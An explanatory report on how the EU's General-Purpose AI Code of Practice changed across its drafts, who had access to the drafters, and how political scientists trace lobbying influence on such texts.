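# Who changed the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice? Tracing its drafts to stakeholder input

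## What is the Code of Practice, and which texts are being compared?

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (the Code) is a set of voluntary commitments that companies can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act, the European Union's law on artificial intelligence. It concerns general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT, which can perform a wide range of tasks and be built into many different products. Thirteen independent experts, most of them from computer science and AI governance, wrote the Code. They published three drafts, on 14 November 2024, 19 December 2024 and 11 March 2025, and delivered the final text on 10 July 2025. They added, merged and removed commitments between the first draft and the final text. The European Commission counted more than 1,400 participants in the process, including AI companies, academics, civil society groups, rightsholders and national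 governments.

### The duties behind the Code

The Code spells out duties contained in two articles of the AI Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024. The first, *Article 53* in the European Commission's consolidated text, applies to every provider, meaning a company that develops a general-purpose AI model and places it on the EU market, whether for payment or free of charge. A provider must keep technical documentation of its model, covering training, testing and evaluation results, and give it to the authorities on request. It must also give downstream providers, the companies that build AI systems on its model, the information they need to understand what the model can and cannot do and to meet their own legal duties.

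The other two duties in the article concern training material. A provider must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law and, in particular, for identifying and respecting rights reservations. A rights reservation is a rightsholder's machine-readable refusal to let others use works for text and data mining (the automated analysis of large bodies of material). The provider must also publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the content used to train the model. Providers of open-source models are exempt from the two documentation duties unless their models carry systemic risk, but they must still have a copyright policy and publish the training summary.

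*Article 55* adds duties for a much smaller group, the providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk. They must evaluate their models with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. They must also assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure with adequate cybersecurity. Serious incidents must be reported without undue delay to the AI Office, the Commission unit that organised the drafting of the Code and supervises providers.

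All of this takes up less than a page of the law. Article 55 contains no rule on who should carry out the evaluations, how much risk is acceptable, or what a company should publish about its findings. The law left those details to the Code, and most of the argument over the drafts was about them.

### What counts as a systemic risk

Article 55 obliges providers to assess "systemic risks". Point 65 of *Article 3*, also in the European Commission's text, defines these, in plain words, as large-scale dangers that come specifically from the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models, have a significant impact on the EU market, and can spread through the chain of companies and products that rely on a model. "High-impact capabilities" are those that match or exceed what the most advanced models can do. The impact can be significant because a model reaches so many users, or because of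 actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.

Because capabilities are hard to measure, the Act also presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps a computer performs.

The Act's definition of systemic risk can support either a long or a short list of risks. It covers harm to "fundamental rights", so large-scale discrimination by an AI model could count. *Recital 110*, one of the explanatory paragraphs that precede the Act's articles, supports that reading, because its examples of systemic risk include the dissemination of discriminatory content. But the definition also requires a systemic risk to be *specific* to high-impact capabilities, and models far behind the frontier can produce discriminatory content too. Stressing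 this requirement leads to a short list of dangers that appear only in the most capable models. Because the text supports both readings, the drafters had room to choose, and "the Act required it" is a weaker explanation for a change to the list than it may first appear.

### Why a company would sign

*Article 56* is the legal basis for the Code. It requires the AI Office to encourage and facilitate codes of practice that cover at least the duties in Articles 53 and 55. Codes should set clear objectives, contain commitments or measures, with key performance indicators (KPIs) "as appropriate", and take account of the interests of everyone concerned, including people affected by AI. The AI Office may invite providers and national authorities to "participate" in drawing up a code. Civil society, academia, downstream providers and independent experts "may support the process", although in practice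 independent experts wrote the drafts.

Signing the Code is voluntary, but the Act's duties apply to every provider, whether or not it signs. A provider that doesn't sign must demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance", which the Commission then assesses. In its questions and answers on the Code, the European Commission promises signatories that enforcement will focus on whether they keep to the Code, which should give them more predictability and less paperwork. It also said that for a year from 2 August 2025, when the duties began to apply, the AI Office would treat signatories that had not yet implemented every commitment as acting in good faith. The Commission's power to enforce the duties with fines began on 2 August 2026.

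However, the preamble to all three drafts acknowledges that adherence to the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance. *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert and colleagues, 2025) keeps this point almost word for word from the earlier versions.

Companies and drafters both had something to lose if the process failed. If no code was finished by 2 August 2025, or if the AI Office found it inadequate, the Commission could write binding common rules itself, and companies had no assurance that they would like those rules better. The drafters needed a text that the major providers would sign and that would satisfy the AI Office and the AI Board, the body of member-state representatives, which jointly assessed whether the Code was adequate. A drafter might therefore soften a clause because a company had asked for it, or without any request because they expected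 companies to refuse to sign otherwise, and the resulting text would look the same in either case.

The approval procedure has changed since the experts wrote the drafts, so the older rules are the relevant ones for explaining them. Under those rules, the Commission could also give a code "general validity" across the EU by an implementing act. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in the Official Journal of the European Union, removed that power and gave the adequacy assessment to the Commission, which must take "utmost account" of the Board's opinion.

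Two related documents are not part of the Code. The first is the template for the training-content summary. Article 56 lists the summary's level of detail among the issues that codes should cover, but the AI Office developed the template separately, according to the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025). The second is the Commission's own guidelines on which models and companies the rules cover. The experts wrote neither document, so a company unhappy with either had to take that up with the Commission.

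### The working groups and the four texts

The thirteen chairs and vice-chairs (the chairs) divided the work among four groups:

- Working Group 1 covered transparency and copyright, and therefore the duties of all providers.
- Working Group 2 covered the identification and assessment of systemic risks.
- Working Group 3 covered technical mitigation of those risks, such as safeguards and security.
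- Working Group 4 covered governance, meaning a company's internal responsibilities, incident reporting, protection for whistleblowers and similar matters.

Working Groups 2, 3 and 4 covered only models with systemic risk, and their output gradually merged. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), the final safety chapter, names all nine chairs from the three groups on its title page, so readers cannot tell from authorship alone which group settled a given clause.

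| Text | Date | Comments due | Structure | Main headings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First draft | 14 November 2024 | 28 November 2024 | One document with measures, sub-measures and open questions; most KPIs still to come | 22 measures |
| Second draft | 19 December 2024 | 15 January 2025 | One document with commitments, measures and preliminary KPIs | 21 commitments: 2 for all providers, 19 for systemic risk |
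| Third draft | 11 March 2025 | 30 March 2025 | Four documents: a list of commitments, then transparency, copyright, and safety and security; no KPIs | 18 commitments: 2 for all providers, 16 for systemic risk |
| Final text | 10 July 2025 | None | Three chapters: Transparency, Copyright, and Safety and Security | 12 commitments: 2 for all providers, 10 for systemic risk |

The numbers in the last column fall by almost half, but they are a poor guide to how much the Code's size changed, partly because its terms changed between drafts. In the first draft, a "measure" was the highest level of promise. From the second draft onwards, the highest level is a "commitment", which is a general promise, and a measure is a step that fulfils it. KPIs, which were later dropped, were indicators for checking whether a company had taken that step.

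The number of headings in a draft can be a poor guide to its content, so whether a duty became weaker or stronger has to be judged from its wording. The second draft merged two of the first draft's measures on documentation into one commitment, and three on copyright into another. It also split a single measure on mitigations into separate commitments on safety and security, and added a commitment on risk evaluation. Overall, it had one heading fewer than the first draft, but it had grown from 36 pages to at least 66. The final text has 12 commitments, which contain 40 measures according to *The European Union's AI code of practice* (Marcelin and Apraxine, 2025), a briefing from the European Parliament's research service.

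The drafts also differ in how finished they were meant to be. Oliver, Peukert and colleagues (2024) called their *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* "light in detail", included open questions to guide feedback, and warned that they might add, remove or modify measures. The chairs had therefore planned from the start to add some of the detail that appeared later, even if stakeholders also asked for more detail in November 2024.

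If a request had no visible effect on the second draft, published in December 2024, the chairs had not necessarily rejected it. They had three weeks between the close of comments and publication. In *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, Oliver, Peukert and colleagues (2024) warned that they might not yet have reached passages that were unchanged, and that feedback they had incorporated at this stage might not survive into the final Code.

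By March 2025 the text was more settled. The chairs described their work on the third draft mainly as streamlining, clarifying and simplifying. They dropped the KPIs, sharpened the reporting commitments instead, and told stakeholders not to expect KPIs in the final version. They also added a Model Documentation Form, where providers can record the required information about a model in one place.

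The final text came more than fourteen weeks after comments on the third draft closed, and more than two months after the Act's deadline of 2 May 2025. The chairs published no other draft between the third and the final text, and the number of commitments for models with systemic risk fell from 16 to 10, the largest drop between any two versions. The European Commission presents the result as three "separately authored" chapters. This division mattered in practice when the company xAI signed only the safety and security chapter.

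Anyone can compare these four texts and see what changed. The chairs also explained some of their thinking. Each draft opens with the principles they followed, including proportionality to risk and alignment with the AI Act, and the safety section of the third draft includes summaries of its changes. They said in general terms that feedback had led to "substantial changes", but they did not publish a reason for each change or a record linking it to a particular submission, meeting or argument. They received 354 submissions on the first draft and 336 on the second. With so many submissions, a good number of the changes will match something that somebody had asked for, including changes the chairs would have made anyway.

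## Who could reach the drafters, and by what routes?

Participants could reach the chairs through written submissions, and all of them could attend online working-group meetings. Model providers also had their own workshops, and national governments, members of the European Parliament and the Commission each had separate contact with the drafters. Some people asked for private meetings and got them.

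### Signing up and commenting in writing

The AI Office opened the process on 30 July 2024 with a public consultation, whose answers were to form the basis of the first draft. The same day, the European AI Office's *Call for Expression of Interest* (2024) invited companies, civil society, rightsholders, academics and other experts to join the Plenary, the assembly of all participants. Providers had to show that they operated in the EU or planned to, and every organisation had to be on the Transparency Register, the EU's public list of lobbyists. Sign-up closed on 25 August. According to the European Commission's *The kick-off Plenary for the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024), nearly 1,000 people attended the first online meeting on 30 September.

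The consultation drew about 430 submissions. Researchers had to file access-to-documents requests to read them, and their correspondence with the Commission gives a rough breakdown. Gorwa, in *Consultation on 'Trustworthy General-Purpose AI'*, referred to 22 documents from model providers and 11 from public authorities. Veale, in *All responses to the consultation on Trustworthy General-Purpose AI*, put the number from other industry organisations at about 60. Providers therefore wrote about 5% of the submissions.

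| Round | Written comments | Time to comment | Working-group meetings | Provider workshops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the first draft | About 430 | 30 July to 18 September 2024 | None | 23 October 2024 |
| First draft | 354 | 14 days | Week of 18 November 2024 | Before the second draft |
| Second draft | 336 | 27 days, over the holidays | 13 to 17 January 2025 | Week of 20 January 2025 |
| Third draft | About 158 general forms and 107 on risk assessment | 19 days | Week of 17 March 2025 | Week of 24 March 2025 |

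The comment counts are not fully comparable, because the AI Office used more than one form for the later drafts. On AsktheEU, a website for requesting EU documents, the researcher Mateus Carvalho repeated approximate figures from the Commission's list. For the second draft, stakeholders submitted about 229 general forms and 150 forms for Working Group 2, which dealt with risk assessment. The total exceeds the 336 submissions the Commission announced, probably because some stakeholders filled in both forms. Each form drew about 30% fewer responses on the third draft than on the second.

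All participants used the same comment form, and each stakeholder could submit only one answer, whether it was a large technology company or a small charity. Participants rated their agreement with each measure, commented in their own words and could attach documents. COMMUNIA (2024), an association that campaigns for the public domain, reproduced the form's instructions in its published response to the first draft. Trade associations also took part in their own right, so they could repeat the position of a company that belonged to them.

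Participants of all kinds complained about the deadlines. The European Writers' Council, which represents authors, called the procedure "rushed" in a private complaint to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president responsible for technology. The technology industry also objected, in a complaint discussed below.

### The working-group meetings

All participants could attend the working-group meetings, which took place online after each draft. According to the European Commission's *Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2024), participants in the November 2024 round gave oral feedback, asked the chairs questions and answered the chairs' questions in interactive polls.

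Participants described more restrictive rules to Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that campaign against corporate influence on politics. *Coded for Privileged Access*, Corporate Europe Observatory's report on the two groups' joint investigation, sets out those rules. Participants submitted questions beforehand through Slido, an online tool that let others vote them up, and the AI Office normally considered the top ten. Sources said it sometimes avoided controversial questions. Anyone who wanted to speak had to apply for a slot, in some cases before the AI Office had shared the document under discussion. Everyone else was muted, had no chat function, and could respond to speakers only with emojis.

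Both descriptions can be accurate, since a few people spoke while hundreds listened. But the voting rule favoured whichever group had the most members in the meeting, and model providers were a small minority.

Organising such a group was difficult. Nicole Pfister Fetz of the European Writers' Council asked for a full list of individual participants and did not receive one. She wrote down the names she saw on the screen and looked people up afterwards to find possible allies.

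Written comments on the second draft were due on 15 January 2025, but the governance group was scheduled to meet on 16 January and the copyright group on 17 January. Participants in those two groups therefore had to finish their comments before they could hear the chairs discuss the text.

### The provider workshops

Only model providers could attend the provider workshops, where they spoke directly with the chairs. The AI Office justified this by pointing out that providers were the "main addressees" of the Code. Article 56 partly supports this reasoning, since it gives providers a larger role in drawing up a code than it gives civil society.

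The first workshop for providers took place on 23 October 2024. *First workshop for general-purpose AI model providers* (European Commission, 2024) states that the chairs would lead the discussion with guiding questions, some of them based on providers' consultation responses. *Commission publishes first draft of General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2024) states that the first draft was based on the consultation and this workshop. Providers could discuss the Code with its drafters three weeks before the first draft appeared, while other participants had no comparable meeting.

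Every later round also had workshops. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists those of March 2025 as the fourth in its timetable. Corporate Europe Observatory reported that the invitation list included fifteen US companies, nearly half of the total, including Google, Microsoft, Meta, Apple, Amazon, OpenAI and Anthropic. European developers such as Mistral AI also took part.

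The AI Office promised from the beginning to take minutes and give them to all Plenary participants, and the Commission repeated the promise in October and December 2024. Yet sources told the two campaign groups that by April 2025 participants had not received any minutes from the provider workshops. Minutes of at least some workshops exist. The Commission's list, as Carvalho repeated it on AsktheEU in 2026, includes about five such documents, but he did not specify which workshops they covered.

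Distributing the minutes would have been of limited help to other participants. The AI Office planned only "high-level" minutes, and the workshops followed the Chatham House rule, under which people may use what they hear but may not reveal who said it. A reader might have learned that providers objected to a clause, but not which ones. The Commission was more open when it drafted its next code under the AI Act, on labelling AI-generated content. It published minutes of the working-group meetings and a list of participants.

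Civil society groups had long asked for a workshop of their own. They got one on 24 March 2025, in the same week as the fourth round for providers and six days before comments on the last public draft closed. The European consumer organisation BEUC was grateful for the workshop. In its *Feedback to third draft of the AI Act's Code of Practice* (2025), BEUC praised the chairs' openness throughout the process but acknowledged that there was limited scope for substantial changes. Dinah van der Geest of the free-expression group Article 19 said the chairs had told workshop participants to expect only minor changes, which she took as proof that civil society's input was secondary.

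### Two opposite complaints about access

Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl published their investigation at the end of April 2025, while the chairs were working on the final text. They interviewed insiders, several anonymously, and analysed lobby papers, including confidential ones that Google and Microsoft had submitted to member states. They concluded that large technology companies had "structural advantages" and used them to weaken the Code, notably on discrimination and copyright.

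Their findings on access are better supported than that conclusion. The Commission's own announcements confirm that providers had repeated workshops that others could not attend, and BEUC confirms the date of the civil society workshop. The claim about the missing minutes is weaker because it rests on unnamed sources. The investigation reports little about what happened inside the provider workshops. None of the people it quotes by name was a chair or worked for a provider, and most represented groups that wanted a stricter Code. The two organisations also campaign against the kind of influence they were investigating, which is a reason to check their interpretation but not to dismiss the documents they obtained.

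The Commission rejected the criticism. Kroet, in *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*, quoted its spokesperson Thomas Regnier as saying that nobody had received "structural favouring" and that all participants had the same opportunity to engage "through the same channels". The second statement is hard to reconcile with the AI Office's provider-only workshops. Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain came close to a better defence. He described the arrangement as a possible compromise in which the AI Office included civil society, which the Act did not require, and gave providers direct access in return.

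Companies had the opposite complaint. In a private meeting with the Commission in January 2025, Google said that other stakeholders "heavily outweighed" model developers. The industry association CCIA had made the same complaint after the first draft on its policy blog, the Disruptive Competition Project. *AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* said that developers were only 4% of roughly 1,000 participants, even though they knew the technology best and would have to apply the Code. CCIA also objected that stakeholders had only ten days to comment on the first draft, which is correct if only working days are counted.

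CCIA's 4% figure depends on what one counts. The campaign groups put the number of approved organisations at nearly 400, and their figures imply that a little over 30 of them were invited to the provider workshops. That would make providers about 8% of organisations, twice CCIA's figure.

Numbers mattered less than they would have in a vote, because the chairs' task was to "synthesise" what they heard, and they could give one well-argued submission more weight than fifty similar ones. Being outnumbered was a disadvantage in the working-group meetings, where participants voted on questions, but much less of one in a workshop attended only by providers and chairs.

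### Governments, Parliament and the Commission

National governments reached the chairs through the AI Board. The chairs presented the first draft to the Board's group on general-purpose AI on 27 November 2024 and reported to the full Board on 10 December. The next day they met the European Parliament's working group on the AI Act. The AI Office scheduled further meetings with the Board's group in January and March 2025.

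Critics considered this too little. An April article in *Verfassungsblog (2025)*, a forum for legal scholars, argued that the drafting was not governed by legal rules of procedure and lacked input from Parliament and oversight from member states. The meetings in November and December show that the claim about Parliament goes too far. But the point about procedure is a good one, because Article 56 contains very little on how to draft a code, so the AI Office largely decided who would meet the chairs and when.

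Governments and politicians also provided an indirect route to the drafters. Besides the papers from Google and Microsoft, the campaign groups found one that BusinessEurope, the European employers' federation, had addressed to the Swedish ministry responsible for AI. Another lobby paper, *Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice*, appears in the German parliament's lobby register. It describes the working groups as "led by members of civil society", which is misleading because their leaders were independent experts selected by the AI Office. Seven members of the European Parliament, all former negotiators of the AI Act, also wrote to Virkkunen at the Commission to express alarm about the third draft, as Agence Europe reported in *Latest version of General Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

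Anyone could also ask a chair for a private meeting. Goethe University's *AI Regulation Made in Frankfurt*, an article about copyright co-chair Alexander Peukert, describes numerous requests from AI providers and other stakeholders to discuss details of the Code. The AI Office encouraged these conversations, which produced "several meaningful clarifications". Peukert was aware of the risk of real or apparent undue influence and kept a public diary. Goethe University's *List of meetings held by Professor Peukert* gives the date, the organisations or individuals and the subject of each meeting. This makes private contacts on copyright easier to trace than most, at least for those with Peukert.

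The most valuable route may have led through the Commission, whose influence on the Code "can hardly be overstated", according to the university's article. The chairs coordinated every draft with the Commission's hierarchy before publishing it, and this was the main reason the final text was late. In some cases the hierarchy sent back detailed comments, so a company that persuaded a senior Commission official could affect the text without meeting a chair. Peukert worked on copyright, where another Commission department was closely involved, so the Commission may have intervened less in other chapters.

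In *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* (2025), Paul Nemitz and Amin Oueslati alleged that leading US companies had bilateral meetings and an exclusive look at the latest text. Nemitz had been a senior Commission official until that year, and Oueslati worked for The Future Society, an AI governance non-profit.

### The contractors who handled the comments

The Commission hired a consortium to help the AI Office run the process. Its members were two consultancies, Wavestone from France and Intellera from Italy, and a Brussels think tank, the Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS). In its call for participants, the AI Office had said that a contractor would probably provide logistical support and that the AI Office and the contractors would work with the chairs "to ensure consistency".

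Insiders told the two campaign groups that the contractors managed relations with stakeholders, handled external communications and collected questions for meetings. They would also review or summarise the written comments that fed into the drafting. Summarising is the most sensitive of these tasks because the chairs had so little time between the first two drafts that they may have relied heavily on summaries. A summary can unintentionally distort the balance of opinion, for example by reducing forty detailed objections to one line. However, no one has published a summary from the process or shown that one was slanted, and the chairs also received the original submissions.

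All three contractors had ties to model providers:

- **Wavestone** announced in 2023 that Microsoft had selected it to help French companies adopt Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant. It received a Microsoft partner award at the end of 2024, while it was already working for the AI Office, and it was also a partner of Google's and Amazon's cloud businesses.
- **Intellera** had belonged since April 2024 to the consulting group Accenture, which called itself a key partner of Amazon, Google, IBM, Microsoft and NVIDIA.
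- **CEPS** counted Apple, Amazon's cloud business, Google, Meta and Microsoft among its corporate members, who pay €15,000 to €30,000 a year.

Under EU financial rules, the Commission should reject a contractor whose conflicting interests could affect its independence. Whether these ties amounted to such a conflict is debatable. Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management whom the campaign groups consulted, said the ties did not automatically create a conflict and the Commission had wide discretion. But he thought they could compromise the contractors' advice and might be democratically problematic. Wavestone declined to say what tasks it had carried out, and the other two contractors did not respond.

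The campaign groups complained about the Commission's choice of contractors to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions (Kroet, *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code*, June 2025). The complaint focused on Wavestone and Intellera, which the groups believed had a direct commercial interest in the rules. The groups also said that the Commission had not answered the follow-up questions they sent after their own investigation (Table.Media, *GPAI Code of Conduct*, 2025). Regnier's reply in April had concerned access to the process, not the contractors.

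Earlier cases did not make the result predictable. The complaint had a precedent from 2020, probably the case described in Keating's *EU watchdog slams Commission for appointing BlackRock as ESG finance advisor*. In that case, the Ombudsman found that the Commission had not adequately considered conflicts of interest when it hired the investment company BlackRock for a study on banking rules. But the European Ombudsman (2023) also examined the Commission's award of a study on EU merger policy to a consultancy specialising in competition law, and closed the case because no further inquiries were justified.

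The Ombudsman does not appear to have published a decision on the contractors' alleged conflict of interest. The Brussels Times' *Complaints to EU Ombudsman surge as AI chatbots reshape watchdog's role* lists three ongoing inquiries into AI, none of which is about the contractors. One concerns possible gaps between the Code and the AI Act, including on reporting energy consumption.

### From access to influence

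Model providers had better access to the chairs than any other group of stakeholders from the start. The first draft still did not suit them, which suggests that access alone did not determine the text. Within weeks, CCIA complained that the draft contained mandatory third-party assessments, which legislators had rejected, and copyright measures that went beyond existing law. The two campaign groups themselves say that most of the weakening came in the third draft, after providers had been attending workshops for months. Repeated meetings may have worn the chairs down, but by then Meta had also said that it would not sign without major changes, and the Commission had begun to promise rules that were friendlier to innovation.

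Direct access also lets companies explain practical problems to the chairs. If a provider shows why a test would not work, the chairs may change the clause because the provider is right, and careful drafters would want to know this before publishing the rule. But other participants could not hear these explanations, so they had no chance to dispute them.

Groups with weaker access still sometimes got provisions they liked. BEUC, for instance, welcomed the third draft's requirement that providers keep their model documentation for ten years after withdrawing a model.

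The changes are also hard to trace because the routes with the best access left the fewest public records. COMMUNIA and BEUC published their comments, but most of what providers said in their workshops is unknown. If the chairs changed a clause after a company asked for it orally, and a civil society group had asked for something similar in writing, only the group's request would be visible today. A comparison based on published documents is therefore likely to miss some of the providers' influence and may credit it to someone else.

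## How can a change in wording be traced to a source?

A company can ask for a change and find it in the next draft without having caused it. Dür (2008), in *Measuring Interest Group Influence in the EU*, defines influence as an actor's ability to shape a decision in line with its preferences. By this definition, a match between the request and the new wording is not enough to show influence, because the company must also have contributed to the change.

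Dür explains why this is hard to establish. Interest groups work through several channels, including public campaigns and the mere prospect that companies will invest elsewhere. A group that has shaped the first proposal has little reason to lobby later. Groups also work against each other, and one that stops a clause from getting weaker has influenced the text even though comparing the drafts will show no change.

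Researchers have tried to get around these difficulties by counting granted requests, comparing texts by computer, asking participants who they thought had influence, and reconstructing decisions step by step.

### Counting granted requests

Preference attainment is the share of an actor's stated requests that the final text meets. To measure it, Dür divided the EU's position in the Doha round of world trade talks into 19 aspects and checked how many matched the demands of business. For the Code, a researcher could list what an industry association asked for in March 2025 and check each request against the final text.

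This works even when the lobbying is secret. Whatever providers told the chairs in their workshops, any effect should be visible in the text.

But the method also counts luck as influence. If a safety group asked for something the chairs favoured anyway, the group is credited with a success it did nothing to bring about. Requests can also be bargaining positions. A company that would be content with a longer deadline may ask the chairs to delete the whole clause, and then be counted as having lost when it gets the longer deadline. Simple counting also ignores how much each issue matters to a group. Dür gives the example of a group that succeeds on only 20% of its issues, but on all the ones it cares about most.

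### Comparing texts by computer

Klüver (2009), in *Measuring Interest Group Influence Using Quantitative Text Analysis*, proposed using a computer to compare interest groups' positions with the final policy and find out which groups got what they wanted. One program for this, Wordfish, places texts on a scale according to how often they use particular words. Bunea pointed out in *To Wordfish or Not?* that researchers had conventionally used such tools on party manifestos and legislative speeches. Comments on a draft code are harder to analyse this way because they repeat the draft's vocabulary even when the commenters want a clause deleted.

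In a much larger study, *Studying Lobby Influence in the European Parliament*, Suresh, Radojevic and colleagues (2023) compared about 49,000 position papers from 2,558 lobby groups with the speeches and amendments of members of the European Parliament. They checked the results against retweets and publicly disclosed meetings because no list of proven links existed. Their best method scored 0.77 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. They warned that a match does not necessarily mean the lobby group influenced the politician.

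The language models they used to study amendments correctly identified a change from "shall" to "should" as turning a requirement into a recommendation, and small edits like this matter in a draft code. But the models tended to produce unfounded explanations when an amendment deleted or added a whole article, so the researchers limited this part of the study to changes within existing articles. Today's models would probably make fewer such mistakes. Even so, a deleted clause leaves no new wording to match with anyone's request, and the chairs deleted or merged a lot of text between March and July 2025.

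A simpler kind of program measures only how much a text has changed. *Tracking Amendments to Legislation and Other Political Texts* (2016) presents DocuToads, which calculates the smallest number of edits needed to turn one version of a law into another. Its developers compared the results with 525 amendments that other researchers had identified by hand. DocuToads could show which passages of the Code changed most, but not who asked for the changes.

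### Asking the people involved

Researchers can also ask participants how much influence they and others had, or ask outside experts. Dür calls the result "attributed influence". For the Code, the nearest equivalent is the interviews that Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl conducted with insiders. People who were present can take into account phone calls and conversations that left no written record.

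Such answers measure a group's reputation for influence, which may differ from its actual influence. In research on EU trade policy that Dür cites, non-governmental organisations complained that they had little influence and business had a lot, while business lobbyists complained of the opposite. Participants in the Code made the same complaints, which therefore don't help much in working out who prevailed. Some answers are also tactical. An association may exaggerate its success to impress its members, and a company may play down its own to avoid provoking opponents. Even neutral experts may rely on the common belief that big companies are powerful.

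### Process tracing and its four tests

Process tracing means testing a causal claim about one case by looking for the evidence that each rival explanation predicts. The researcher establishes what a group wanted, whom it reached, how the decision-makers responded and what they then wrote. Most changes to the Code have four main possible explanations: a request from a particular actor, the chairs' own judgement, the wording of the AI Act, and the need to win signatures.

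The last of these explanations is close to lobbying. Dür would count it as a form of influence, since decision-makers often anticipate what powerful groups will accept. For example, he argues that the European Commission is likely to consider how farm lobbies will react before it proposes agricultural reforms. But the chairs could soften a clause for this reason without a specific request, so the evidence for the two explanations should differ.

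Collier (2011), in *Understanding Process Tracing*, uses four tests to classify evidence. Suppose, for example, that a second draft requires providers to keep records of their safety tests for five years, a company asks for eighteen months, and the third draft says eighteen months. The claim to test is that the company's request caused the change.

| Test | Possible evidence | If the evidence exists | If it does not |
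|---|---|---|---|
| Straw in the wind | The company complained publicly about the five-year rule | The claim becomes slightly more likely | The claim becomes slightly less likely |
| Hoop | The request reached the chairs before they finished the third draft | The claim survives, but so do its rivals | The claim fails |
| Smoking gun | In an email, a chair tells a colleague to adopt the company's figure because the company asked for it | The evidence confirms the claim | The claim becomes somewhat weaker, because the chairs may have agreed on this orally |
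| Doubly decisive | A complete drafting log records the reason for every edit, and the only reason for this one is the company's request | The evidence confirms the claim and eliminates its rivals | The claim fails |

Most documents have dates, which makes the hoop test easy to apply to a single document but harder to apply to a company. A letter sent after the third draft can't have caused a change in that draft, but the company that sent it may have made the same request weeks earlier in a workshop.

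Even copied wording does not prove that a company caused a change. If the third draft repeated a whole sentence from the company's letter, the chairs had almost certainly used the letter. But they might have already decided to shorten the period and used the company's sentence because it was convenient. In that case, they would have weakened the rule even without the letter.

Collier does not treat the boundaries between the tests as rigid, and he notes that several straws in the wind can add up to important evidence. In a 2019 addendum, he stressed that rival explanations do not always exclude one another. For example, the chairs may have found five years excessive and then chosen the new figure because of the company's letter.

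The gaps in the evidence affect process tracing more than the other methods. Researchers who insist on evidence for every step in the process may conclude that a group had no influence when a document is merely missing. Dür therefore expects process tracing to underestimate influence. He expects preference attainment to overestimate it and recommends combining the two methods, but admits that this leaves open what to do when they disagree.

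### A worked example with numbers

Bayes' rule, a formula for revising a probability given new evidence, makes the reasoning behind these tests explicit. In *Explicit Bayesian Analysis for Process Tracing*, Fairfield and Charman (2017) explain how to apply it to a single political decision. They consider Collier's four categories unnecessary, because evidence can be stronger or weaker by any degree. The strength of evidence depends on how much more likely it is under one explanation than under another.

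Take the invented clause again, with invented numbers. A researcher knows that the chairs shortened the period but has not yet seen the new figure. She gives a 30% probability to the company's request having caused the change and 70% to the chairs' own judgement. She then sees that the new period is exactly eighteen months. If the company caused the change, she would expect this match 80% of the time, since the chairs might also have compromised on a longer period. If the chairs acted on their own, they could have picked one, two or three years, so she puts the chance of a match at 20%. The probability that the company caused the change is now:

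(0.30 × 0.80) ÷ (0.30 × 0.80 + 0.70 × 0.20) = 0.24 ÷ 0.38 ≈ 63%

Now suppose several other groups had also asked for eighteen months. Fairfield and Charman advise researchers to name each rival explanation instead of lumping them together as "the company did not cause it". The researcher might start with 30% for the company, 30% for the other groups and 40% for the chairs' own judgement. The match is just as likely if the other groups caused the change as if the company did, so each of those two explanations ends up at 0.24 ÷ (0.24 + 0.24 + 0.08), or about 43%.

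If nobody else had asked for eighteen months, but the AI Act already set that period for similar records, the chairs would probably have chosen it anyway. A match would then be 80% likely under either explanation, so finding one leaves the researcher's estimate unchanged at 30%.

| Situation | Chance of the evidence if the company caused the change | Chance if it did not | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
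| Only the company asked for eighteen months | 80% | 20% | 63% |
| Several other groups asked for the same | 80% | 46% | 43% |
| The Act already used that figure | 80% | 80% | 30% |
| The new clause repeats an odd mistake from the company's letter | 20% | 0.5% | 94% |

The last row shows why a smoking gun is strong evidence, though rare. The chairs would seldom copy a mistake, but they would be far less likely to make the same one by chance.

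These percentages depend heavily on the starting point. A researcher who began at 60% instead of 30% would reach 86% in the first situation. Fairfield and Charman accept that such numbers are partly arbitrary in qualitative research, and they value the method mainly for showing where people disagree and for training intuition. They suggest calling evidence decisive when it is roughly 1,000 times more likely under one explanation than another. The evidence in the first row of the table is only four times more likely. Other scholars doubted whether the benefits of the Bayesian approach outweighed its drawbacks, and *Understanding Bayesianism* defends the approach in reply.

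Two of their rules are useful even without numbers. The first is to treat testimony as evidence that a particular person made a statement, and to ask how likely that person would be to make it if it were false. A Commission spokesperson would probably deny favouritism whether or not it had occurred, and a campaigner against corporate lobbying would probably suspect it either way.

The second rule is to give less weight to sources that depend on each other. If a trade association repeats a member company's position, or a newspaper reports a campaign group's findings, the second document adds little to the first.

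### The documents that exist

The best starting point is the submissions that stakeholders published themselves, such as those of COMMUNIA and BEUC. They are dated and often refer to specific measures. However, groups also write such papers to show their members that they are active, so a paper may not make clear which points the group cared about most. The papers that Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl obtained from Google and Microsoft were confidential, so they may be franker. But the public knows of them only because two critics of the companies found them useful.

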